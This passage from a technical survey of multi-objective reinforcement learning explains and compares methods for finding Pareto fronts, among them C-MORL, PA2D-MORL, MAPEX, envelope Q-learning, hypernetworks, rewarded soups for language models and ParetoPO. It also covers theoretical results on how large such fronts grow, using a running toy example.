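|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 6 | D |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | A |
| 3 | 5/14 | 4.21 | 4.43 | B |
| 4 | 1/3 | 4.33 | 4.33 | B or D, already known |
| 5 | 2/5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | A or B, already known |

Plotted against $w$, the best known score is made of straight pieces and bends upwards at each tie, while the score of any undiscovered policy is a single straight line. The line's lead over the best known score is therefore also made of straight pieces and bends downwards at each tie, so it must be largest at a tie or at one of the two ends. If no policy leads at any of those points, none leads anywhere, and the search can safely stop with A, B and D as a convex coverage set.

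The same geometry helps choose which weight to try first. Between two solved weights, the best achievable score cannot rise above the straight line joining their scores. After the first two solves, the score at 5/14 could therefore improve by at most 3.21. After the third, the score at each of the new ties could improve by at most 0.2. A board willing to lose up to 0.2 could stop there, with the same three policies and two fewer solves.

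All this assumes that every solve finds the true best policy. If the learner fails to find B at 5/14, the search ends with only D and A, and with no sign that anything is missing.

### Populations of policies for robots

In simulated robot tasks, the states and actions are continuous, the policies are neural networks, and training a single network can take a million steps or more. Researchers therefore often train a population of policies together, keep the non-dominated ones, and use them as starting points for training new ones.

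*Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGMORL, the usual baseline for later methods, and seven test environments in which robots must, for example, run fast while using little energy. PGMORL keeps an archive of non-dominated policies. It uses the results of earlier training to predict how much each objective would change if a policy were trained further under given weights. It then selects the pairs of policies and weights with the best predicted effect on the front, trains each policy under its weights, and updates the archive. At the end, it interpolates between policies to make a continuous set.

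According to *PA2D-MORL*, the predictions can leave the population stuck in a local optimum. In *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computation needed for exact selection grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

#### C-MORL: raise one objective, hold the others

C-MORL, by Liu and colleagues, first trains a handful of policies with fixed weights and saves intermediate versions of them. It then selects the policies in the emptiest parts of the front, using a measure called crowding distance. For each objective, it measures the gap between a policy's two neighbours as a share of the objective's whole range, then adds up these shares to get the policy's crowding distance. It further trains the policies with the largest distances, along with the best policy for each objective.

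From each selected policy, C-MORL tries to improve one objective $l$ at a time while keeping the others above a floor:

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_l^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \geq \beta\, V_i^{\text{previous}} \ \text{ for every other objective } i$$

Here $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. In practice, the algorithm adds a penalty that grows steeply as an objective approaches its floor. Because the floor is a fraction of the previous step's value, the other objectives can fall gradually, which lets the policy move along the front.

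In the programme, suppose C-MORL starts from D and raises group 1's reward with $\beta = 0.6$. Group 2's reward at D is 6, so its floor is 3.6, and the best option for group 1 that meets this floor is C. From C the floor is 2.4, and the best option is B. From B the floor is 1.8, which rules out A, so the search stops there. C can be reached with a floor but not with a weighted sum. For robots, whose policies can change by small amounts, Liu and colleagues got the best results with $\beta = 0.9$, though 0.5 and 0.7 did almost as well.

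C-MORL had the highest hypervolume on all ten tasks it was tested on, which had two to nine objectives and included robots and the heating of buildings. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.3% to 18%. Its clearest advantage was in scaling, as three of the five rivals, including PGMORL, failed to finish a heating task with nine objectives within 100 hours. The evidence that crowding distance matters is weaker. On a four-legged robot with three objectives, it gave a hypervolume about 5% higher than random selection, but there were only three runs, and their results varied by more than 5%.

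#### PA2D-MORL: improve every objective at once

*PA2D-MORL* replaces PGMORL's predictions with a direction computed from the policy itself. It divides objective space into sectors and, in each one, randomly selects one of the policies furthest from a poor reference point. For each selected policy, it computes one gradient per objective, which is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises that objective fastest. It then chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of these gradients as short as possible.

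For example, a policy with only two parameters might have gradients of (2, 0) for the first objective and (0, 1) for the second. The shortest combination puts weight 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, giving the direction (0.4, 0.8). A small step in that direction raises both objectives at the same rate, 0.8. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest combination is zero, so no small step improves both objectives, and the policy may already be on the front.

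This moves policies towards the front but does not spread them along it, so after a third of the training, the method devotes half of its effort to filling gaps. It finds two neighbouring policies that are far apart and trains them in opposite directions to cover the space between them. It also trains the best policy for each objective on that objective alone, to extend the ends of the front.

*PA2D-MORL* reports a higher hypervolume than PGMORL and two older methods on all seven robot tasks, with six runs each. The lead over PGMORL was 18% for a two-legged walker but only 0.1% for a running robot called HalfCheetah. Filling gaps seems to matter at least as much as the new direction. On a humanoid robot, the method's hypervolume was 42.9 million without gap filling, below PGMORL's 44.8 million, and 51.2 million with it. The paper does not compare the method with C-MORL.

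#### How much does selection matter?

Shi and colleagues tested a very simple baseline that trains one policy for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced weights, with no selection. Its hypervolume was higher than PGMORL's on five of six robot tasks, often by a wide margin, and almost equal on the sixth. Shi and colleagues attribute the result partly to the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, but PGMORL uses it too, so differences in implementation may explain much of the gap.

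The result also makes *PA2D-MORL*'s lead harder to interpret. PGMORL scored about 5.8 million on HalfCheetah in both papers, which suggests the scores are on the same scale. *PA2D-MORL* also scored about 5.8 million there, while the evenly spaced weights scored 11.2 million. On a four-legged robot, *PA2D-MORL* scored higher, with 6.8 million against 6.0 million for the evenly spaced weights. How well each policy is trained may matter as much as which policies and weights an algorithm selects.

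Choosing which weightings to train on can improve the front even when the rest of the method stays nearly the same. Shi and colleagues' method predicts how much each weighting would add to the front, and gives a bonus to weightings whose effect is uncertain. In three runs per task, this raised the hypervolume on all six tasks by 1% to 85% compared with random weights. The method also needed far fewer networks than PGMORL. On a hopping robot with three objectives, it used 108 policies, while PGMORL's archive grew to 4,023.

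### Starting from specialists

All of these methods assume that someone knows the objectives before training begins. Often people discover what they want only afterwards, for instance when a robot trained for speed turns out to be unsteady. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start from policies that have already been trained, each on a single objective. Their method, MAPEX, reuses these specialists, the stored experience from their training, and their critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. It works as follows:

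1. Find a gap between two neighbouring policies on the current front, with wider gaps more likely to be chosen. The midpoint of the two value vectors sets the target weights. If the specialists were A and D, the midpoint would be (5.5, 3.5), so the weights would be in the ratio 11 to 7.
2. Mix the specialists' stored experience in proportion to the weights. For each recorded action, use the critics to estimate how much better it is than the new policy's own choice on each objective, and take the weighted sum.
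3. Train the new policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving much more influence to those with a high sum. Add the policy to the set and repeat.

A critic trained on one specialist's experience can be unreliable on another's, so each specialist's experience needs its own critic for every objective. Training these critics later from the stored data worked about as well in the tests.

On a hopping robot, MAPEX used 100 samples to reach hypervolume levels that took MOPDERL, an evolutionary method that began with the same specialists, about 100,000. That is 0.1% of the samples, although the paper's abstract gives 0.001%. The count also appears to leave out the runs that evaluate each new policy, which take five episodes of up to 750 steps.

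The advantage disappears if the specialists do not exist yet. Thakar and colleagues also compared the methods from scratch, with the same total number of training steps for each (2 or 4 million, depending on the task). MORL/D, the third method, trains policies for many weightings and lets them share experience. The mean hypervolumes over five runs, in millions, were:

| Task | MAPEX | MOPDERL | MORL/D |
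|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11.9 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| Hopper | 3.34 | 3.17 | 4.31 |
| Swimmer | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.093 |
| Walker2d | 3.09 | 3.47 | 6.52 |
| HalfCheetah | 11.0 | 15.5 | 18.8 |

MAPEX did not come first on any of the five tasks, and its policies were the furthest apart on all of them. It is therefore a weaker choice for a new project, but it can produce a front from existing work with little extra work. Thakar and colleagues tested it only with two objectives. They also note that it can't discover behaviour missing from the stored experience, and that blending may fail when the specialists behave very differently, as when one humanoid walks and another crawls. If the programme's records came only from attempts to do the best for one group or the other, MAPEX could find a compromise like B only if those attempts included the actions B requires.

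## Training one model to cover all trade-offs

Storing a separate network for each policy gets unwieldy once an archive like PGMORL's grows to thousands of policies. The alternative is to train a single network, called a preference-conditioned policy, that can follow any trade-off. It receives a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ along with the observation, so it picks actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$. During training, the algorithm repeatedly samples weight vectors and trains the network to maximise the corresponding weighted sum of rewards. A person can then change the policy's behaviour by adjusting the weights, perhaps with a slider, without retraining.

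### Sharing experience between weights

Abels and colleagues trained a network of this kind in 2019. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, which makes better use of what the agent has already found. The method's network takes a state and a weight vector and outputs a value vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for every action.

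The agent stores each step as a state, an action, a reward vector and a next state. This record stays valid whatever weights the agent was following at the time, so the algorithm can reuse it for many others. For each stored step and each sampled $\mathbf{w}$, it computes a target:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a, \mathbf{w}')$$

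The envelope update maximises over weights as well as actions, so a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ can benefit from a solution the network found under different weights $\mathbf{w}'$. Suppose the network has matched the programme's policies to the wrong weights, giving D when group 1's weight is 0.5 and A when it is 0.2. The older update uses only the entry for its own weights, so at 0.5 it keeps learning from D, which scores 3.5. The envelope update compares both entries and learns from A, which scores 5.5. At 0.2, it learns from D, which scores 5, instead of A, which scores 2.8.

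The network then minimises a blend of two errors:

$$L = (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big\|^2 + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big|$$

The first error compares whole vectors. It is hard to minimise on its own because the best vector jumps from one solution to another as the weights change. The second error compares only weighted scores, which change smoothly. During training, $\kappa$ starts at 0, so that the network first learns realistic value vectors, and gradually rises to 1.

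If the values are stored in an exact table, repeating the update leads to the best score for every weight vector. This is not guaranteed with a neural network, and the maximum covers only the weights sampled for the current batch. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a tree whose 64 leaves hold fruits with different amounts of six nutrients, where each fruit is the best choice for some weights. On a coverage score with a maximum of 1, envelope Q-learning reached 0.987 and the older update 0.914. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, envelope Q-learning had about twice the average utility of the older update (321 against 163), although the five runs varied a lot.

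### Networks that generate other networks

Conditioning a single network on the weights asks it to represent both the control of a robot and every way of trading off the objectives. A hypernetwork divides the work. It takes the weights and outputs the parameters of a second, ordinary network, which then controls the robot. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, use the form

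$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = M f(\mathbf{w}) + b$$

where $\theta$ is the full list of the policy's parameters, $f$ is a small network that turns the weights into a few features, and training adjusts $f$, the matrix $M$ and the list $b$. With two features, every policy would be the same base network $b$ plus two adjustments, in amounts that depend on the weights.

The MORLAX algorithm trains one hypernetwork for the policy and another for its critic, and runs thousands of simulated robots in parallel on a graphics processor. In each round it draws a few weight vectors, assigns each to a large group of robots, and updates both hypernetworks from the pooled results. Using a few vectors with large groups often worked better than using thousands of different vectors, possibly because averaging over many robots makes each update less noisy. Some groups always receive a vector that puts all the weight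 on one objective, so that the ends of the front get regular training.

Janwani and colleagues compared MORLAX with AMOR, a preference-conditioned network that also uses a graphics processor, and HYPER-MORL, an earlier hypernetwork method built for ordinary processors. All three ran on the same desktop computer. The times below are how long each method took to reach the lowest of the three final hypervolumes on that task.

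| Task | Hypervolume in millions: MORLAX | AMOR | HYPER-MORL | Seconds: MORLAX | AMOR | HYPER-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 5.75 | 5.74 | 5.58 | 144 | 54 | 4,955 |
| Walker | 6.48 | 3.07 | 5.28 | 143 | 1,420 | 4,454 |
| Ant | 30.5 | 29.2 | 27.0 | 506 | 1,772 | 13,339 |
| Hopper | 14.8 | 8.14 | 5.97 | 53 | 1,013 | 12,728 |
| Humanoid | 5.45 | 3.55 | 0.74 | 92 | 1,365 | 25,050 |

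MORLAX had the highest hypervolume on every task, though on Cheetah the difference was negligible and AMOR reached that level sooner. The largest speed-up, 271 times on the humanoid, somewhat overstates MORLAX's advantage because MORLAX only had to match HYPER-MORL's very low result. MORLAX took 31 minutes to reach its own best result, still far less than HYPER-MORL's seven hours. Hardware also accounts for much of the speed-up. On Cheetah, MORLAX was 34 times faster overall and simulated 23 times as many steps per second.

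The more practical result comes from training a simulated humanoid called BRUCE on six objectives, including energy efficiency, smoothness and arm swinging. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes, whereas AMOR had needed five days for seven objectives on a different robot. BRUCE walked faster and more efficiently with policies that swung its arms than with policies that kept them rigid, although this link was not written into the rewards.

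These comparisons change several things at once. *MOCHA* (Madabushi, Janwani and Tucker, 2026) tests the hypernetwork more cleanly by comparing it with a plain conditioned network, using controllers trained for robots of many different shapes. The hypernetwork achieved a hypervolume 28% higher on Cheetah and 5% higher on Walker, and trained in about a third of the time.

### Making the outcome follow the weights smoothly

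However well the model is trained, a weighted sum makes the outcome jump from D to B when group 1's weight passes 1/3, and no slider position reliably selects a mix of the two.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff score:

$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\tau \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(I_i - V_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

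Here $I_i$ is a value that no policy exceeds on objective $i$, and $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\tau$ shrinks, the score depends more and more on the largest weighted shortfall alone. For problems with finitely many states and actions, where policies may randomise, they proved that:

- each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, and it is on the front
- every point on the front is best for some positive weights
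- a small change in the weights moves the best value vector by at most a fixed multiple of that change, as long as no weight falls below a chosen minimum.

In the programme, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\mathbf{I} = (10, 6)$, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give a mix of B and D worth about (4.54, 4.23). Raising group 1's weight to 0.26 changes the outcome only slightly, to about (4.66, 4.17). A board could therefore sweep the weights and see the whole front.

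The smoothed score still does not add up over time steps, so their algorithm, CMDPI, maximises it through a series of ordinary problems:

1. Evaluate the current policy and work out how much a little more of each objective would raise the score.
2. Use these amounts as weights to combine the rewards into one.
3. Improve the policy on that single reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy.
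4. Repeat from step 1.

Suppose the policy is B and the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Group 1's weighted shortfall is 0.75 and group 2's is 2.25, so the next round rewards group 2 almost exclusively. The penalty keeps the policy from jumping to D and then having to come back. The policy instead moves part of the way, and the combined reward changes before it overshoots. After $k$ rounds, the gap to the best score is at most a constant divided by $k$.

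The proofs do not extend to neural networks, so the evidence for the deep version of CMDPI is experimental. Across eight benchmark tasks with discrete actions, it had the best average rank on hypervolume among six methods, at 1.75. A simpler variant, PCSAC, came second at 3.00, and C-MORL, which keeps separate policies, averaged 4.12. CMDPI also ranked first on average utility across weights, but its lead (3.12 against 3.38) is well within the uncertainty. Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC on robots with continuous actions, because the full update is hard to keep stable there. Without a learned model of the environment, PCSAC tied with a rival method, COLA, on hypervolume.

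### Several rewards for one language model

Developers of language models face the same problem. A common way to tune a chatbot is to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the chatbot's score. But people want different things, and a model trained to be harmless may become too evasive for users who want it to be as helpful as possible. Developers can train a separate reward model for each quality, but someone still has to decide how to combine them, and a full training run for every combination is expensive.

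In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) used less compute by tuning one copy of the same pre-trained model on each reward, then averaging the copies' parameters. For two rewards, the average is $\theta = \lambda_1\theta_1 + \lambda_2\theta_2$, with coefficients that add up to 1. This takes two training runs, however many compromises people later want. Users can choose their coefficients by trying several on sample prompts.

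It is not obvious that this should work, because averaging two networks' parameters is very different from averaging their behaviour. The method rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged model scores at least the average of the two specialists on each reward. If the specialists were A and D, the halfway model would have to reach at least (5.5, 3.5). The second, stronger hypothesis is that the averaged models trace the front. When randomising is allowed, (5.5, 3.5) is just below the programme's front, so the halfway model would need to do slightly better, for instance (6, 3.5).

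Rame and colleagues tested averaging on news summaries with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using one reward for completeness and one for accuracy. It produced a front shaped much like the one from separate runs with different reward weightings. On a measure where lower is better, averaging scored slightly worse on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). Because the true front is unknown, these results show only that averaging can match the more compute-intensive method.

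#### When averaging parameters is optimal

The mathematics explains when to expect success. Suppose each reward falls off quadratically around its specialist's parameters:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \eta_i\,\|\theta - \theta_i\|^2$$

The number $\eta_i$ is the curvature, or how quickly the reward drops as the parameters move away. If the user gives the rewards weights $\mu_i$, setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters:

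$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\,\eta_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i \mu_i\,\eta_i}$$

This is a weighted average of the specialists, so some soup is exactly optimal. However, its coefficients depend on the rewards' curvatures as well as the user's weights. If the harmlessness reward is three times as curved as the helpfulness reward, a user who weights them equally needs 75% of the harmless specialist and 25% of the helpful one.

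Curvature can also differ from parameter to parameter. Averaging is still optimal if the two rewards have the same curvature as each other in every parameter. Otherwise each parameter would need its own coefficient, but a soup has only one for all of them. If the two curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2 in every parameter, and each specialist beats the other by the same margin on its own reward, then by the formula for equal weights the loss is at most 2.8% of that margin. For a factor of 10, it is at most 17%.

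Real rewards are only approximately quadratic, and only near the starting point, so the copies must share a pre-trained model. The method also does worse when rewards strongly conflict. In image-captioning tests, training on the combined reward beat averaging the copies when one of the two rewards was a metric that conflicted with the others.

#### Learning the objectives from people's comparisons

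Rewarded soups needs a separate reward for each objective, but people often compare two outputs without saying which objective mattered. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer "incomparable" as well as "first", "second" or "equal". They treat incomparable cases, which developers often throw away, as evidence of conflict between objectives such as speed and safety. They then fit a model in which this answer becomes more likely as the differences on separate objectives diverge.

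From these labels, they recover a reward for each objective and then optimise weighted sums of the recovered rewards. If the fitted model reproduces the person's comparison probabilities exactly, their theorem gives the following guarantees:

- With two objectives, the policies found in this way lie on the true front.
- With three, those for roughly balanced weights are on the front. For the rest, no policy can improve every objective by more than a stated margin, which even in the worst case is a quarter of the widest range of any objective.
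- With more than three, the guarantee becomes vacuous.

The guarantee doesn't cover the whole front, because the recovered objectives can be less distinct than the true ones. With two objectives, a weight $w$ on the first recovered reward acts like a true weight of $\tfrac12 + c\,(w - \tfrac12)$, where $c$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The two objectives may also be swapped. If $c$ is 1/4 in the programme, moving the slider from end to end covers only true weights from 3/8 to 5/8. The board would find A and B but never D, the best policy for group 2. The work is mainly theoretical, illustrated with a small grid world, so we don't yet know how well people's labels would support it for language models.

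#### Ranking answers by dominance

Language models that act as agents have objectives beyond the quality of their text. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents to answer correctly with few calls to tools such as a search engine. Their method, ParetoPO, first trains on a weighted sum, which it scales up when recent results have extended the best front found so far. In the second stage, it samples several attempts at each question and sorts them by dominance. Undominated attempts get rank 1, those that only rank 1 dominates get rank 2, and so on. The strength with which training reinforces an attempt is

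$$A = N - \rho + 1 + \beta\,(\hat{r} - 0.5)$$

where $N$ is the number of ranks, $\rho$ is the attempt's rank, $\hat{r}$ is its weighted score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the rank, and $\beta$ is at most 1.

Suppose four attempts earn the rewards of A, B, C and D, and a fifth earns the dominated pair (6, 3). With equal weights, (6, 3) scores 4.5 and beats C, which scores 4. Under the ranking with $\beta = 1$, C gets 1.75 and (6, 3) gets 1, so training no longer favours a dominated attempt over an undominated one.

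On 500 competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO reached 80.0% accuracy with 0.9 tool calls per problem. A method that rewarded only accuracy reached 77.8% with 2.1 calls. Cutting needless calls may have helped accuracy, which suggests the two objectives conflicted less than they seemed to. However, ParetoPO doesn't let users adjust the trade-off in a trained model. Its published front consists of snapshots taken during training, and a different weighting still requires a new run.

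### What the weights do and do not control

A slider over weighted sums gives no more proportional control than rewards an engineer sets by hand. With a perfectly trained model of the four policies and a slider with 101 positions, the board would get D at 34 positions, B at 6 and A at 60, and A and B would tie at the remaining one. Most movements of the slider would have no effect, while the few that switched policies would change the outcome a great deal.

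Trained models add errors of their own. In the ParetoPO experiments, raising the weight on accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 worsened both objectives, lowering accuracy on the mathematics problems from 80.0% to 78.7% and increasing tool calls from 0.9 to 1.1. Madabushi and colleagues note that the best policy for a user's weights sometimes comes from entering slightly different weights. They therefore run an evolutionary search over the inputs of their trained network to extract a good front, so training one model does not remove the need to search.

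Errors are likely to be larger for trade-offs that get little training. On Yang and colleagues' fruit tree, both algorithms were close to optimal with 32 solutions but covered the front less well with 128. Random sampling can also draw too few weights from narrow regions. Suppose MORLAX trained on the programme with its recommended minimum of eight weight vectors per round, two fixed at the extremes and six drawn at random. B is best for only 1/15 of all weights, so about two thirds of the rounds would include none of those weights. The network might still learn B from the other rounds, but a user couldn't tell from the slider alone whether it had.

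Inferring the right weights from behaviour is not easy either. Yang and colleagues gave their agent a single score and had it infer the hidden weights behind it. On the fruit tree task, the agent put at least three quarters of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes. In Super Mario, with 100 episodes, it put the most weight on the wrong objective in two games out of five.

A continuous control also doesn't show people what their distinct options are. For one walking speed, Janwani and colleagues plotted 30,720 policies for BRUCE and picked out three to describe. Smoother scores, such as Kubo and colleagues', remove the sudden jumps but make this problem worse, because almost every setting then gives a slightly different outcome. A committee that wants to debate a few distinct proposals has to sample settings, measure the results and decide which differences matter.

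### When the environment changes

A model that covers all trade-offs in one environment may not do so in another. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) points out that each environment can have its own front and defines two goals. One is to learn every policy that is on the front in at least one environment. The other is to learn, for each set of weights, the policy with the highest average utility across environments.

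These goals can conflict. Suppose the programme also runs in a second district where B is worth only (3, 3) and the other policies are unchanged. C dominates B there, but B still belongs to the first kind of set because it is on the front in the original district. With a weight of 3/8 on group 1, B is the best choice in the original district, but averaged over the two districts it scores 3.75 and A scores 4.38. An agent that can't tell which district it is in should therefore choose A, while one that can observe the district should choose B in the original and A in the second. If nothing identifies the environment directly, the agent has to infer it from the results of its actions.

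Teoh and colleagues built a benchmark that varies the starting states and dynamics of several tasks, and measured how much of each environment's best front a single agent could recover. In experiments that took more than 1,700 days of combined computing time, leading algorithms generalised poorly. Training on many weights therefore does not by itself prepare a model for new conditions.

MOCHA is more encouraging, but it addresses an easier problem because the hypernetwork receives the robot's design as an input. It learned controllers for two kinds of robot, each with six adjustable design parameters. When the training algorithm compared actions across all designs together, the network learned much the same behaviour for every body, so the algorithm had to compare actions only within each design. The designs came from the same range the network had trained on, so the results do not show how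 it would handle a body outside that range or a change that nobody had measured.

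## How large the front is and what it costs to compute

Papers that offer an alternative to the Pareto front often begin by arguing that the front is too large. Hayes and colleagues write that it is "typically too large, and may be prohibitively expensive to retrieve". Kim and colleagues cite them for this claim but omit the "may", which makes it slightly stronger. Luo and Pappas note that much of the literature regards exact fronts as infeasible to compute except in very small problems.

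Hayes and colleagues add that if policies may randomise, mixtures of a much smaller set of policies reproduce the whole front. This qualification matters because most of the alarmingly large fronts reported in the literature come from problems where policies must be deterministic.

### Four conditions that keep the front small

Mandow and colleagues proved that the front stays manageable when four conditions hold together:

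- Every run ends within $d$ steps.
- Rewards are whole numbers between fixed limits.
- Every action has a certain result.
- Later rewards count in full.

Let $q$ be the number of objectives and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The front then has at most

$$(Rd+1)^{q-1}$$

value vectors. The proof is short. Each objective's total is a whole number with at most $Rd+1$ possible values. Among all vectors that agree on the first $q-1$ totals, only the one with the highest last total can be undominated, so the last objective adds nothing to the count.

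Suppose the programme runs for ten rounds and the board picks one of the four policies in each. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences. Rewards run from 1 to 10, so $R$ is 9 and the bound is 91. The true front has only 31 points, because the order of the choices doesn't matter and many combinations give the same totals.

The original Deep Sea Treasure problem also meets all four conditions, so it is a poor guide to how hard fronts are to compute in general. Mandow and colleagues point out that earlier work on computing whole fronts had mostly covered problems of this kind.

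### What happens when a condition fails

If any one of the conditions fails, the front can grow exponentially. Without the limit on rewards, for example, an agent could choose between rewards of $(0, 2^i)$ and $(2^i, 0)$ at each step $i$. Every sequence of choices gives a different pair of totals, and none dominates another because whatever one objective gains, the other loses. After $d$ steps there are $2^d$ undominated vectors, which is 1,048,576 for 20 steps. If the rewards were $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ at every step, 20 steps would give only 21.

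Discounting can have the same effect. If each round of the programme counts half as much as the one before, the order of choices matters, and the ten-round front grows from 31 points to 3,070. A process with a 50% chance of ending after each step behaves like one with a discount factor of 1/2, so chance can have this effect too. If the process never ends, a single state with two actions is enough for an infinite front, because a policy with memory can follow any endless sequence of choices.

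Mandow and colleagues prove that the number of solutions on the front can be exponential or infinite when a condition fails. They conclude that this happens in the vast majority of interesting cases, but their proofs don't establish that, because how often it happens depends on the rewards that people actually write down.

The explosions in the size of the front are also less troubling than they look. In the example with rewards of $2^i$, all the vectors lie on one straight line. With three steps and rewards of 2, 4 and 8, the two totals always add up to 14. An agent that always picks the first action gets $(0, 14)$, and one that always picks the second gets $(14, 0)$. An agent can get $(6, 8)$ on average by tossing a biased coin at the start and following the second policy with probability 3/7. Mixing these two policies with different probabilities gives every point on the front on average,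 however many points it has.

The discounted programme's 3,070 points can be reduced in the same way. For any weights on the two groups, the best choice is the same in every round, so if the board may randomise, it needs only three plans: A throughout, B throughout and D throughout. Even without randomising, the board would lose little by dropping most of the points, because Group 1's totals run from about 2 to about 20 in steps of less than 0.006. Rounding them to one decimal place leaves fewer than 200 distinct totals.

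None of this helps a board that must commit to a deterministic policy and cares about small differences, or one that judges each run separately.

### A front that someone counted

Mandow and colleagues also measured how quickly a front grows when moves have random outcomes. They changed Deep Sea Treasure so that the submarine can move only right or down, and where both moves are possible, it goes the wrong way 20% of the time. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and the treasures lie at the bottom of the grid. They varied the size of the problem by changing how many of the leftmost columns they kept.

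They computed the exact front by working backwards from the treasures. They also ran vector value iteration, the method that stores a set of vectors for every state, with one change: it rounded every vector to a fixed precision at each step. Rounding limits how many different vectors can exist, so it keeps the sets small. The numbers of vectors in the front were:

| Columns kept | Exact | Rounded to 0.02 | Rounded to 0.1 |
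|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 56 | 34 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,542 | 107 | 29 |
| 6 | 34,243 | 143 | 36 |
| 10 | not finished in 96 hours | 491 | 108 |

A problem with six columns has six solutions when moves are not random. When randomness is added, most moves can lead to either of two cells, and the exact method could not solve problems with more than six columns within the time limit because it has to combine the vectors from both cells. Combining two sets of 34,243 vectors produces more than a billion pairs.

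Rounding lost very little. With six columns, the 36 rounded vectors had a hypervolume of 253.0, compared with 252.6 for the exact front. The rounded score is higher only because rounding moves some vectors up, such as from 4.96 to 5.0, so the hypervolume includes outcomes that no policy achieves. With three columns, rounding to 0.1 lost one of the six vectors and still raised the score from 57.9 to 58.6. Each step can add an error of up to 0.05, and these errors can build up over a run, so a user who picks a rounded vector should expect only roughly those values.

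The results were less encouraging in a second test, where an agent moves around a square grid in all four directions and 5% of the time moves in a random one. On a 25-cell grid, the rounded method finished within 12 hours only at a precision of 1.0, where the front had 19 vectors. On a 16-cell grid, it managed a precision of 0.1 and found 74 vectors. The obstacle was the number of intermediate combinations, not the size of the final fronts, which are small enough to print on a page. If four neighbouring cells held 74 vectors each, a single action would produce about 30 million candidates.

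These 2020 results are for one family of algorithms, all of which search for deterministic policies, so they don't show how many corners the front has when policies may randomise.

### Too many corners, even with randomising

If policies can randomise, the achievable values form a polytope with finitely many corners. Even an infinite front can then be described by its corners, and we can measure its size by counting them. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that giving policies memory does not enlarge this polytope, as long as all objectives share the same transition probabilities.

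The front can still have too many corners to list. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) constructs a family of problems with $n$ states and two objectives in which the front has $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $\log n$. The number of corners therefore grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, though it may grow more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly $\log_2 n$, a problem with 1,000 states would have about $10^{30}$ corners. No algorithm could list that many in reasonable time, including the search that follows the front's edges, which has to visit every corner.

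The construction starts from a known result about routes through a network. Suppose every road has two costs, such as time and money. Researchers had already found networks with $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ routes that are each the single best one for some weighting of the two costs. Etessami and colleagues turned such a network into a decision process with two target states, red and blue, where the objectives are the chances of ending in each. At every junction the agent picks a road. It then continues with probability 1/2, and otherwise it ends in red, in blue or nowhere. They set the probabilities so that a route with $n$ roads and a total first cost of $c$ ends in red with probability

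$$\frac{2hn - c}{8h\,2^n}$$

where $h$ is the highest cost of any road. The formula for blue is the same with the second cost. A cheaper route therefore means a higher chance, and every corner of the route problem becomes a corner of the new front.

The same formula shows that these corners differ little. No route can cost more than $hn$, so the numerator lies between $hn$ and $2hn$. Every route therefore gives at least half the highest possible chance of red, and likewise of blue. A user who can accept half the highest chance could take any route. The chances are also tiny, below one in a hundred million with 30 roads. The theorem rules out an efficient method of listing every corner in every problem, but few users would care about the differences between the corners in its example.

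### Getting within a stated factor

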